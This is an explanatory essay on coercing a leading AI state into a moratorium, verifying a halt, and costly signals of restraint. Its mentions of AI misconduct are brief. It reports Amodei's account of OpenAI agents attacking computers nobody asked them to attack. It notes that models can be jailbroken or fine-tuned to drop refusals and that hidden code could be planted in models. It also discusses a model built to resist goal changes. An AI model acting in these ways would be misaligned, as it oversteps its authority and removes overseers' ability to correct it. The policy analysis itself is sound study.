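The leading state could also make itself harder to hit. The biggest data centres are still hard to put underground, but that may change. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and a reactor like those on some aircraft carriers might supply that much power covertly. It also reports that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, the same computing would need about 12 megawatts in five years.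 The state might also disperse its computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers a future in which developers could train models well on thousands of scattered consumer devices. Checks on specialised AI chips would then miss this training, and so would most attacks on data centres.

A rival that had to keep attacking would probably know most about its target before the first attack, because the leading state would then move its work, search for spies and stop telling the public where it was building. A single attack might still be enough if the rival expected to use the delay to negotiate.

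## Whether a state could be made to accept a moratorium

The coercion argument's fourth premise is that the leading state would agree to halt rather than fight. No government has yet told another to stop building AI or face attack, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of coercion and from the terms people now propose for a halt.

### Why it is harder to stop a state than to deter it

Compellence is hard partly because the target has to back down in public. Schelling gave other reasons in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A state that wants to deter can announce its threat and wait for the other side to move, but a state that wants to compel has to start something, such as a blockade, and keep it going until the other side gives way. It also has to set a deadline, because otherwise the target can keep promising to comply next month. If the deadline is too short, however, the target may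 be unable to comply. For example, an American president who wanted to meet a one-week Chinese deadline would first need legal authority to shut down private research, and the companies could go to court.

The demand is also harder to define. An army can obey a demand not to invade by staying where it is, but a demand to withdraw doesn't specify how far. A demand to halt AI development could mean no larger training runs, no use of AI to do AI research, no AI research even by people, or the destruction of existing models. A state that had stopped its training runs might think it had complied, while its rival thought it was stalling.

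The target must also believe that giving in will end the pressure. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. Eight years later, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its own nuclear weapons.

The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied about 200 military threats of this kind made between 1918 and 2001. Threats by nuclear-armed states worked about a fifth of the time, and threats by other states about a third of the time. Those figures may understate how well coercion works, since a state that expects to lose often gives way before anyone threatens it openly. But they give little reason to expect that a nuclear arsenal would make a demand for a halt succeed.

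### Why the leading state might yield or refuse

Delaney thinks the United States would probably back down. In Delaney's view, American voters care far more about avoiding a nuclear war than about gaining a decisive advantage, and a settlement that left both countries as great powers would give Washington most of what it wants. If China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably also agree to limit its own AI. The president might not even have to admit giving in, because he could say the country was slowing down for its own safety.

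China could also make it less useful for the United States to continue. It could plant hidden code in American models, or claim to have done so, and the US military might then be unwilling to trust them with important work. At the extreme, a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could wreck electronics across the United States and set AI back by years. Delaney lists that option, but it would be an act of nuclear war, and a president might respond to it that way.

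He suggests that a state might refuse out of pride, among other reasons. Officials who want a confrontation could present any concession as weakness, and a government that cares most about power might accept a real risk of war for the chance of dominance. A government might also think it could continue development in underground or scattered data centres.

Fear of further demands could matter as much. Sechser argued in 2010 that powerful states often fail to coerce weaker ones because the weaker state expects that giving in would bring another demand. Washington could refuse a moratorium for the same reason. If it gave in to a threat against its data centres, Beijing might next threaten them over arms sales to Taiwan.

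A simple calculation shows how some of these reasons combine. Suppose the leading state assigns a value of 100 to a superintelligence that works, 0 to a halt by both sides, −100 to a rival's superintelligence, and −1,000 to either a nuclear war or a loss of control. The state prefers to halt if it thinks the chance that carrying on would lead to war is above the figure in the table.

| Its estimate of the chance of losing control | If the rival would race on and win | If the rival would halt too, with a 10% chance of cheating and winning |
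|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 10% |
| 5% | 14% | 5% |
| 10% | 9% | 0% |

A government that sees no danger in its own AI and expects its rival to carry on will halt only if it thinks the chance of war is nearly one in five. If it instead sees a 10% chance of disaster and expects its rival to halt too, it hardly needs a threat to make it stop. A rival that wants a halt might therefore achieve more by persuading the leading state that AI is dangerous and offering to stop as well than by making its threats more frightening.

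### Chip controls and sanctions

The mildest pressure now in use is the American restriction on selling advanced chips to China. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical account of the policy in The Cairo Review, says that American officials worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI, then focused on China, and in October 2022 imposed controls that also bound companies in other countries.

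American export controls on advanced chips have hurt Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban, not money. But China's best models have stayed within months of the American ones, and nobody has measured what the gap would be without the controls. China's own restrictions on Nvidia chips make the effect of the American controls harder to isolate.

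The United States has hardly tried to use the controls as compellence. It has never offered to lift them if China stops work on AGI, so China cannot end them by complying. The controls show that a state can slow a rival for years without a war, but not that it can make the rival stop. They also do not affect chips the rival already has.

China can also use supplies to put pressure on the United States. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. After Trump and Xi met later that month, China suspended those controls for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that would have extended its own export restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries. The American concession was small and Washington got something in return, but the case supports Delaney's view that an American government will bargain under pressure.

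Wider sanctions have a mixed record. The standard study, by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, counted about a third of cases as at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 successes from an earlier edition and accepted only five, mainly because force or the threat of it had decided many of the others. The United States and China would also be far harder to isolate than the usual targets.

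Severe sanctions can bring on the war they are meant to prevent. In July 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets, which in effect cut off most of its oil, and demanded that it withdraw its troops from China. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller cites Japan as a desperate state that started a disastrous war, and thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel similarly desperate.

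### An ultimatum, with the roles reversed

An ultimatum adds a deadline and a threat of force to a demand. Suppose China's public models are about six months ahead of the best American ones, and the few informants left in its increasingly secretive industry report rumours of much stronger systems. The Chinese government refuses to discuss AI. American companies are already spending all they can, and cutting the Chinese lead to three months would not help much if an intelligence explosion took only weeks. Members of Congress begin to argue that the president should order China to halt, and should attack if it does not, with nuclear weapons if necessary.

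Many Americans who would call a Chinese ultimatum blackmail can probably imagine supporting an American ultimatum to a China that was ahead. Reversing the roles, so that the United States is ahead and the frightened officials are in Beijing, makes it easier to see why those officials might think about force. The thought experiment therefore supports the argument's first two premises, that rivals would feel threatened and would rather act than wait.

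If the United States demanded that China stop developing superintelligence, most Americans would expect China to put its missiles on alert and move what it could underground rather than obey. There would have to be a reason to expect Washington to respond differently to a Chinese ultimatum. Elections may be one, since voters could punish a president who risked their cities to keep developing superintelligence. But China has about 600 nuclear warheads and the United States has several thousand, so Americans might be more willing to assume that a Chinese ultimatum was a bluff.

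An ultimatum also leaves little room for compromise. In July 1914 Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept a list of demands. Serbia accepted most of them, and Austria-Hungary declared war anyway. A demand for a complete halt to AI could also lead to war if the leading state offered to stop its largest training runs but would not let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

### Treaties enforced against outsiders

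A demand from many states that also binds them is easier to accept than one from a single rival. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, call for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, with international monitoring of even small groups of advanced chips. Under their plan, if a country outside the ban began building a dangerous data centre, the members would tell it that they were afraid for their lives and ask it to stop. If it refused, they would destroy the site by sabotage or conventional air strikes, even if the country had nuclear weapons.

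Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal is very close to the coercion argument, but its goal is different. MAIM is meant to stop a rival from gaining sole control of superintelligence, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build it, because they expect it to kill everyone regardless of who owns it. Members of the moratorium who shared that belief would have a strong motive to carry out the threat. A government that did not share it would see foreign powers preparing to bomb its territory because of a theory.

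MIRI researchers drafted a moratorium treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. The draft is easier to accept because people could keep using today's safe applications, so a government would give up future systems but keep those its economy already uses. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

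A coalition that included both leading powers could put enormous pressure on any other state, but it would have much less power over those two. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, and no other member could stop it. If either leading power left an AI treaty, the other would again have to choose between racing and making threats.

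ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, would use trade restrictions first. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour suggest export controls on countries that build data centres above a certain size, and sanctions or embargoes on those that automate too much of their economies or let general-purpose AI into military command. They add that countries have a right to defend themselves against a state that pursues superintelligence. Their ban would take effect only once enough countries had joined, so that no country had to disarm alone. They oppose a purely American ban on new data centres for the same reason, and because companies could still build abroad or improve their methods.

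Trade pressure has worked before on countries that stayed out of a treaty. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in them with countries that had not joined, and eventually every country joined. But cheap substitutes existed for most of those chemicals. A treaty that requires a minimum membership may also never take effect. The 1996 ban on all nuclear tests needs 44 named states to ratify it, and 30 years later it is still not in force.

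Some campaigners, including people at ControlAI, want middle powers to start a moratorium without the United States and China. Their coalition would restrict trade with any state that pursued superintelligence and press the superpowers to join. A few middle powers have leverage, because the chip industry relies on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory, but all three depend on American military support. When the United States wanted fewer chipmaking machines to reach China, the Dutch government tightened its export rules. The Dutch would need a very strong reason to restrict exports to the United States in the same way.

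### The call to slow down from inside the companies

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading American laboratories, some of them senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but did not ask for a halt. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

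The letter matters to the fourth premise because a president under foreign pressure would ask his own experts whether a halt was sensible. If many of them already wanted the ability to slow down, he could agree to a halt without seeming to surrender. Agreeing would be harder if the companies' leaders told him they were months from victory.

Dario Amodei went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two spent on making AI systems safe could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every leading company, then co-ordinating limits among companies in democracies, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

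The last of Amodei's three steps has four levels, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He would start with narrow deals, such as a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would come later. He thought a full pause was unlikely because it would be very hard to verify. He also wanted tighter chip controls and stronger protection against theft, and argued that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate.

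Amodei's plan relies on the same lead both to slow down for safety and to keep military superiority. Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks the democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. On public tests they are ahead by about seven months, less than the year or two he wants. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to secure would be long enough, but a country that used all of it for safety would be level with China when it reached the most dangerous stage. Keeping part of the lead for military superiority would leave less time for slowing down.

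Bauschard adds that China could see a large American lead as a sign that its chance to act is running out. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it thought American companies were nearing AGI. In that case, the measures meant to make a slowdown possible could help cause a preventive attack.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. It mainly proposes an American law that would, among other things, make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country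 joined. The answer would show whether he objects to any pause or only to a unilateral one.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, even if it applied to every small improvement from January 2027. The 14-day version that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay automation by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but a two-month delay is shorter than a seven-month lead, so the United States could accept it and stay ahead without Chinese help.

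Lifland thinks safety will take many years, far longer than any American lead would last. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Leahy and Alfour reject this kind of unilateral first move, although a pause in research is much easier to reverse than a ban on building data centres.

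Nuclear testing offers precedents for both views. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not, and within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty. In 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet tests, but the United States did not follow, and after about 18 months the Soviet Union resumed.

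### Whether a pause can hold, and whom it favours

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a voluntary moratorium would fail. Some proposals would have states stop once a model showed a dangerous ability, such as hacking, but armed forces want those abilities. Without a way to check compliance, each side would also carry on because it suspected the other of working in secret. They conclude that states would break such a treaty unless a threat of force backed it.

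Supporters of a ban can accept most of this, since MIRI's draft relies on verification and ControlAI's plan includes sanctions. The point about armed forces is harder to answer. States have given up useful weapons before. President Nixon ended US work on offensive biological weapons in 1969, but he thought they added little to an arsenal that already included nuclear weapons, and few generals would say that about superintelligence.

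China has a different objection, that a pause would keep it in second place. The Soviet Union made a similar complaint about the Baruch Plan. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times as calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". Such critics can cite Anthropic's call to lock in a lead, which presents a 2028 with democracies far ahead as the future to aim for and one with China close behind as the future to avoid.

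Whether the suspicion is fair depends on the terms.

| Terms | Likely effect on a seven-month American lead |
|---|---|
| Both countries stop where they are | The United States keeps the better models |
| Both stop at the same fixed level of ability | China catches up when it reaches the limit |
| Both slow to the same pace | The United States stays ahead |
| Both slow, and the United States tightens its chip controls | The lead probably grows |
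| Only the United States slows | The lead shrinks, perhaps to nothing |

Amodei's plan for China is closest to the fourth row. A fixed limit would be easier for China to accept and harder for the United States, which would be giving up its lead. The United States would still have more chips, so it could pull ahead again if the agreement collapsed. A treaty might therefore have to limit stocks of chips as well as the models trained on them, which would cost American companies far more than Chinese ones.

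The last row may be too pessimistic about Washington. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If distillation roughly halves the American lead, as the Institute for Progress believes, a modest American slowdown would shorten that lead by less than the length of the slowdown. The effect would weaken as Chinese laboratories relied more on their own research.

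*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column by Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express, uses the race model by Roussel and colleagues to criticise Amodei's plan. When the leader in that model pauses and the follower races, the follower stops when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Sinha notes that Amodei devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing information with Beijing about accidents. The model does not include chip supplies, so it cannot show that chip controls are useless, but it does suggest that evidence of danger could do more than a chip shortage to make China want a halt.

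### What inspectors would have to show

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* points out that verification would let the US and China slow down without trusting each other. To verify a halt, inspectors would have to establish that neither side had a large hidden stock of chips, that no one was using the declared chips for forbidden training, and that researchers were not finding ways to do the same work with far fewer chips. They would also have to detect cheating early enough for the other side to respond.

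The three tasks are connected. Satellites start to miss data centres when they are as small as about 10,000 H100 chips. That many chips, running at 40% of their rated speed, could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in about two months, if outside estimates of its size are right. A training run 100 times as large would take them about 16 years, so a hidden site of that size would not matter much at present efficiency, but methods and chips improve. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that the cost of training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has fallen from about $43,000 to $73. If the computing needed for the larger run fell by the same proportion, it would take less than two weeks. This is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training.

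A ban on research would be the hardest part to check, because researchers can keep their ideas in a notebook. A limit on the speed of AI development would also be hard to check. Amodei models such a limit on SALT, the American-Soviet talks that produced limits on missile launchers in the 1970s. Sinha objects that satellites cannot measure a rate of self-improvement the way they could count launchers. METR's work at Anthropic supports him, since even with inside access METR could not have told whether the company was keeping to a limit of twice its earlier pace.

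A waiting period might be easier to verify, since inspectors could look up when a company finished a model and when its researchers first used it, but they would still have to be inside the company's building. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any commitment verifiable, but Sinha points out that bank examiners work for the supervisor, not the bank. Beijing would have little reason to trust evaluators invited by an American company that could redact their reports.

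Governments could start preparing before they agree on a limit. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI abilities and to prepare verification measures. This would help the two countries arrange a halt faster in a crisis, without committing either to one in advance.

### Marking military AI instead of limiting AI

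The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that inspections of this kind can work. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, for two reasons. Civilian and military uses look almost identical, so inspectors would have to examine code and training data to tell them apart. AI is also used so widely in the economy and the armed forces that such an inspection would expose many other secrets, whereas a visit to a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks and aircraft.

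One proposal is for leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Its members might put military systems on separate networks and distinctive hardware, or build in markers that civilian systems lack. There is a precedent in rockets, since the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way in the 1960s, but by the 1970s had put missiles in hardened silos and kept launchers above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. Companies might join the cartel to win government contracts, keep access to markets and get help with the costs of compliance.

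This could make limits on AI weapons possible but would do little to stop a race to superintelligence. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the great powers will reach each milestone at about the same time and that breakthroughs will be fairly public. The coercion argument is about a state that gets well ahead, possibly in secret. Such a state could develop a superintelligence in a civilian data centre, with no military markings, and decide afterwards what to use it for.

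Under a broad moratorium such as MIRI's draft, which would stop training above a certain scale whatever its purpose, inspectors would not need to separate civilian from military AI. They would still have to distinguish running permitted models from training forbidden ones, without learning the other side's secrets. A leading state that thought inspectors could not do this would have a reason to refuse the halt even if it feared a war.

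## How a leading state could reassure its rivals

A leading state that refuses to halt can still try to make its rivals less afraid of what it will do if it succeeds. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint. The United States would try to show, before it had superintelligence, that it would never use the technology to destroy or subjugate other countries, so that China had less reason to attack. The United States would keep developing AI and might still gain a decisive strategic advantage.

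Although some Americans would see such reassurance as a concession to Beijing, Patell and Guest argue that it would benefit the United States, because even a war the country won would be extremely costly. At times during the Cold War, the United States gave up some ability to win a nuclear war by designing its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable.

Restraint addresses only the fear of conquest, not the fear that the leading state will lose control of its AI.

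### How much reassurance a rival needs

A promise can prevent an attack without removing all of a rival's fear. In a model by Patell and Guest, the rival attacks if it thinks its chance of being subjugated is above c/V, where c is what it would lose in a war now and V is what it would lose through subjugation. If subjugation would be ten times as bad as war, the threshold is 10%.

Even before Washington promises anything, Beijing may doubt that superintelligence could bring a decisive advantage, that the United States will gain one, or that Americans would use it against China. If Beijing puts these chances at 50%, 60% and 40%, its estimate of the combined risk is 12%. Washington could then bring that estimate below the 10% threshold by persuading Beijing to lower the last figure from 40% to just under a third. If Beijing were certain of the first two, Washington would have to get the last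 figure below 10%. Beijing might also expect to catch up within a few years, in which case the promise would only have to hold until then.

A dramatic breakthrough could quickly remove the first two doubts, and a promise that had been good enough might then no longer be. The threshold for attacking would also fall if Beijing thought it could sabotage American data centres with little risk of escalation. If it expected an attack to bring it only a fiftieth of the harm that subjugation would, it would attack whenever it put the chance of subjugation above 2%.

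### Promises that cost something

Beijing would learn little from a speech promising restraint, because an American government that planned to dominate China would give the same speech. A costly signal is more informative, or changes what the American government will want to do later. Patell and Guest consider four types of costly signal.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A president makes a public pledge and would lose face by breaking it |
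| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A government mobilises troops in a crisis |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | A government maintains a base in an ally's country |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some or all of the cost if it keeps its promise | A government leaves a deposit with a neutral third party |

A state can show that it is willing to fight by mobilising troops or maintaining a base, but costs like these are poor evidence of restraint. Suppose a war would cost the United States 20, and dominating China would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. If a gesture costing 15 would prevent the war, either government would make it. If the gesture cost 25, the restrained government would prefer the war, but the aggressive one would still make the gesture because it expected to gain 100 afterwards. Any gesture costly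 enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore deter the restrained one too. The same is true of costs paid in instalments, such as the upkeep of a base.

Deposits and tying hands can work by increasing what a government would lose if it broke its promise. If it would lose more than 100, even the aggressive government would keep the promise, and Beijing would not need to know which kind of government it faced.

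The penalty would still have to hurt after the United States had become far stronger, an obstacle Patell and Guest call the power shift. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. Other governments might have no way to punish a state that no longer needed them. A deposit would also deter less, because one worth 10% of America's annual income today would be worth only 1% if superintelligence made the economy ten times as large.

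The other obstacle they identify, the type shift, is that leaders or their aims may change. In 2015 President Obama agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. A president who stays in office may also become more ambitious once domination is within reach. Under the 10% threshold above, Beijing would attack if it thought such a change was more than 10% likely, even if it fully trusted the current president.

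### Taking the option away

A state could avoid both obstacles by making itself unable to break its promise, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the United States could program its long-range missiles to disable themselves if they enter Chinese airspace. A more ambitious version is engineer Eric Drexler's "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack.

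An active shield would have to recognise an attack, but its owner might fake one to unlock it, and a rival might hide a real one to keep it locked. A missile that only has to determine its own location would be harder to fool. With either design, China would need proof that nobody could remove the limits and that they covered most of the American arsenal, because the United States could otherwise attack with unrestricted weapons.

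The guarantee could also apply to the AI. Developers already write model specifications, which set out how a model should behave, and train their models to follow them. They could add a rule that the model must respect other countries' sovereignty, as the United States has promised to do in the UN Charter. A model that followed this rule would refuse to plan a strike to disarm China.

Such a rule would have some value as a signal even if the government could remove it. It could serve as a guarantee only with training methods that don't yet exist, because users still get models to do things their developers have forbidden, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing. Beijing would also need a way to check that the Americans were using the model with the rule and had no other model.

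Even a perfectly obedient model could help with conquest by accident. It might design a better sensor for ocean research that the navy then uses to find submarines. A rule broad enough to prevent this would also block much useful science.

The model would also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacks the rule, and each successor would have to do the same. Developers would then be making AI that resists changes to its goals. Safety researchers generally want the opposite, because people may need to correct a system that turns out to have the wrong goals.

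### Limits built into chips

A chip could enforce some limits regardless of which model it was running. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes putting a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing. This processor could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used without revealing everything about the work. A stricter version could block forbidden work, such as training a model above an agreed size before it had passed safety tests. The processor would accept a new rule only if all or most of the participating governments had signed it cryptographically, so no government could drop a rule by itself.

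The technology might still take several years to develop, and both countries would have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that every chip could carry two processors, one made by each side, and lock if the two disagreed.

Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. If they examined one chip in every 1,000 thoroughly enough to find any tampering, they would have a 99% chance of detecting a batch of 5,000 altered chips and a 63% chance of detecting 1,000, but only about a 10% chance of detecting 100. A hundred chips are too few to train a leading model in secret, but one might be enough to steal a finished model from the protected system. Governments would also have to track the roughly 20 million advanced AI chips that companies have already bought,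 which have no such processor.

These chips could support two promises. With a sovereignty guarantee, the leading state would keep its lead but promise not to build anything that threatened its rivals' survival, such as missile defences good enough to stop Chinese retaliation. With a balance-of-power guarantee, it would promise to keep its lead from growing too large, for instance by accepting a limit on its computing power.

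Aarne and Petrie expect the leading state to prefer a sovereignty guarantee, but a rival has good reason to refuse one. Nobody can list in advance every technology that might defeat a nuclear deterrent, so inspectors might eventually have to monitor the leading state's entire research effort. By the time a new danger appeared, the rival might also be too far behind to do much about it. The rival would do better to demand a balance of power while it still had the military and economic strength to bargain.

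### Rules on who may use the system

Washington could also make it harder for a president to use superintelligence for conquest. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials who have been cautious about using force, limiting access to models that lack the sovereignty rule, and declaring that the United States would not strike first. Congress could end the practice of telling only a handful of its members about the most secret weapons programmes.

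These measures need no new technology, but Congress would have to pass new laws and presidents would have to obey them. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to report military action to Congress within 48 hours and end it after 60 days unless Congress approves. An attack planned by superintelligence might be over before the first deadline. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by autonomous weapons might meet neither condition. That bill failed, as did two more recent attempts at reform, and the Trump administration maintained that it did not need approval to bomb Iran in 2025.

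New rules could also alarm the country they were meant to reassure. If Washington suddenly restricted the use of AI-designed weapons, Beijing might conclude that Washington was close to having some.

Patell and Guest argue that limits on the government would matter even though companies build the models, because the armed forces would probably buy the technology or work more closely with the companies that make it. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A believable promise would also have to cover company staff, who might use a system before the government had it.

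### Shared access and deposits

The leading state could also share its AI. If the protected chips existed, Aarne and Petrie think the United States could put its best model on chips in China. Chinese users could run it privately and keep using it whatever Washington did later, but they could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. Beijing would not need to trust American intentions as much. But the United States would have to give up much of its lead, and it could still run more copies because it has more chips.

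Alternatively, each side could have the power to switch off much of the other's AI computing by refusing to renew digital licences for its chips. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a less explosive version of MAIM, the proposed system of deterrence by sabotage. They expect the state that is behind to use this power mainly as leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. But in a crisis over Taiwan, either government might be tempted to shut down computing that the other's hospitals and banks relied on.

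A deposit, or escrow, would give Washington something to lose. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States keep many of its chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. If the deposit were money, Washington might wait to get it back before attacking, but it could leave chips abroad indefinitely and still use them. To attack, Washington would also have to overpower the host and the rival at the same time. The plan would need a host that both governments trusted and that could act before a superintelligence stopped it.

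A punishment could also be automatic. For example, a switch could cut the power to American military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. The 2015 deal with Iran included a diplomatic version: UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. When Britain, France and Germany used this rule in 2025, Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions, so even an automatic penalty may depend on other governments to enforce it. A false alarm would be far more serious with the power switch than with sanctions. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such mechanisms today, and do not claim that it should.

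### Two strategies from RAND

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy depends on American resilience, and much less on China believing American promises. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), they compare the approach of AGI to shooting unmapped rapids rather than rowing in a regatta. In their view, the government has limited control over how fast the technology develops and cannot see far ahead, so its first job is to keep the boat upright.

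The name comes from nuclear strategy, where riding out an attack meant having forces that could survive it, so that a president did not have to respond at once. In the 1950s both superpowers feared a surprise attack. By the late 1960s each had enough missiles in submarines and hardened silos to be reasonably sure of surviving one, and crises became less intense. Frelinger calls time "an asset" because leaders who have it can correct a misunderstanding before they act on it.

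In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also puts resilience at the centre of his strategy, but adds a pledge by the two countries not to attack each other's AI. They would co-operate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate others. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, and also wants the United States to have many ways to retaliate.

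Mazarr's pledge and the one proposed by Patell and Guest mainly protect different countries. A pledge not to attack AI projects helps the leading state, because the state behind it is the one tempted to attack, while a promise not to dominate others helps the state behind. If China pledged not to attack, it would give up a possible way of stopping an American superintelligence, so it would probably want more in return than a similar American pledge.

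Both RAND strategies do more to protect the United States than to reassure China. To reproduce the calmer nuclear stand-off of the late 1960s, Washington would have to accept that China could protect its missiles and networks from American AI.

In *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, another RAND researcher, Chessen (2026), argues that strategies such as a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration all rest on unresolved assumptions. He concludes that the United States should avoid committing itself too early or too late. This advice conflicts with restraint, which reassures a rival only if the leading state gives up some of its options.

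### Whether a rival would believe it

Hendrycks and Khoja say that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". The commitment problem supports their claim, since a state with a decisive advantage could break any promise that depended on its goodwill. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja ignore the possibility of deliberately building trust. They accept that their proposed measures would probably not be enough if Beijing were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use it. But they think it is more realistic that Beijing would be unsure about both, and that several weak measures together might reassure it.

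Suppose Beijing saw a 40% chance that the United States would try to dominate it, and three measures each halved that chance. The estimate would fall to 5%, but that would be too low if a single event could defeat all three measures. For example, a new president determined to dominate China might ignore a pledge, a law and a rule about access all at once. Chips held abroad would be a separate obstacle, so adding them would reassure Beijing more than adding another law.

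Beijing might also misread a sincere signal. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a crisis simulation from the 2010s in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines to show restraint. The Chinese team thought the carrier was now better placed to attack and harder to hit.

Washington is sending mixed signals. Its 2026 defence strategy says the United States does not seek to "dominate" or "humiliate" China, but also calls for a strong defence along the islands off China's coast and a "favorable balance of power" in the region. The Global Times commentary *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’* warned in October that the language of arms control could be used to make an American lead permanent. It also said the two countries could accept reciprocal limits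 if each recognised the other's legitimate security interests. A promise that left China permanently behind would not meet that condition, even if Beijing believed it.

The AI dialogue and incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September have no means of verification or enforcement. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* compares them to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 and used during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. States can easily abandon such arrangements, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. But a state that stops co-operating may at least give its rivals some warning.

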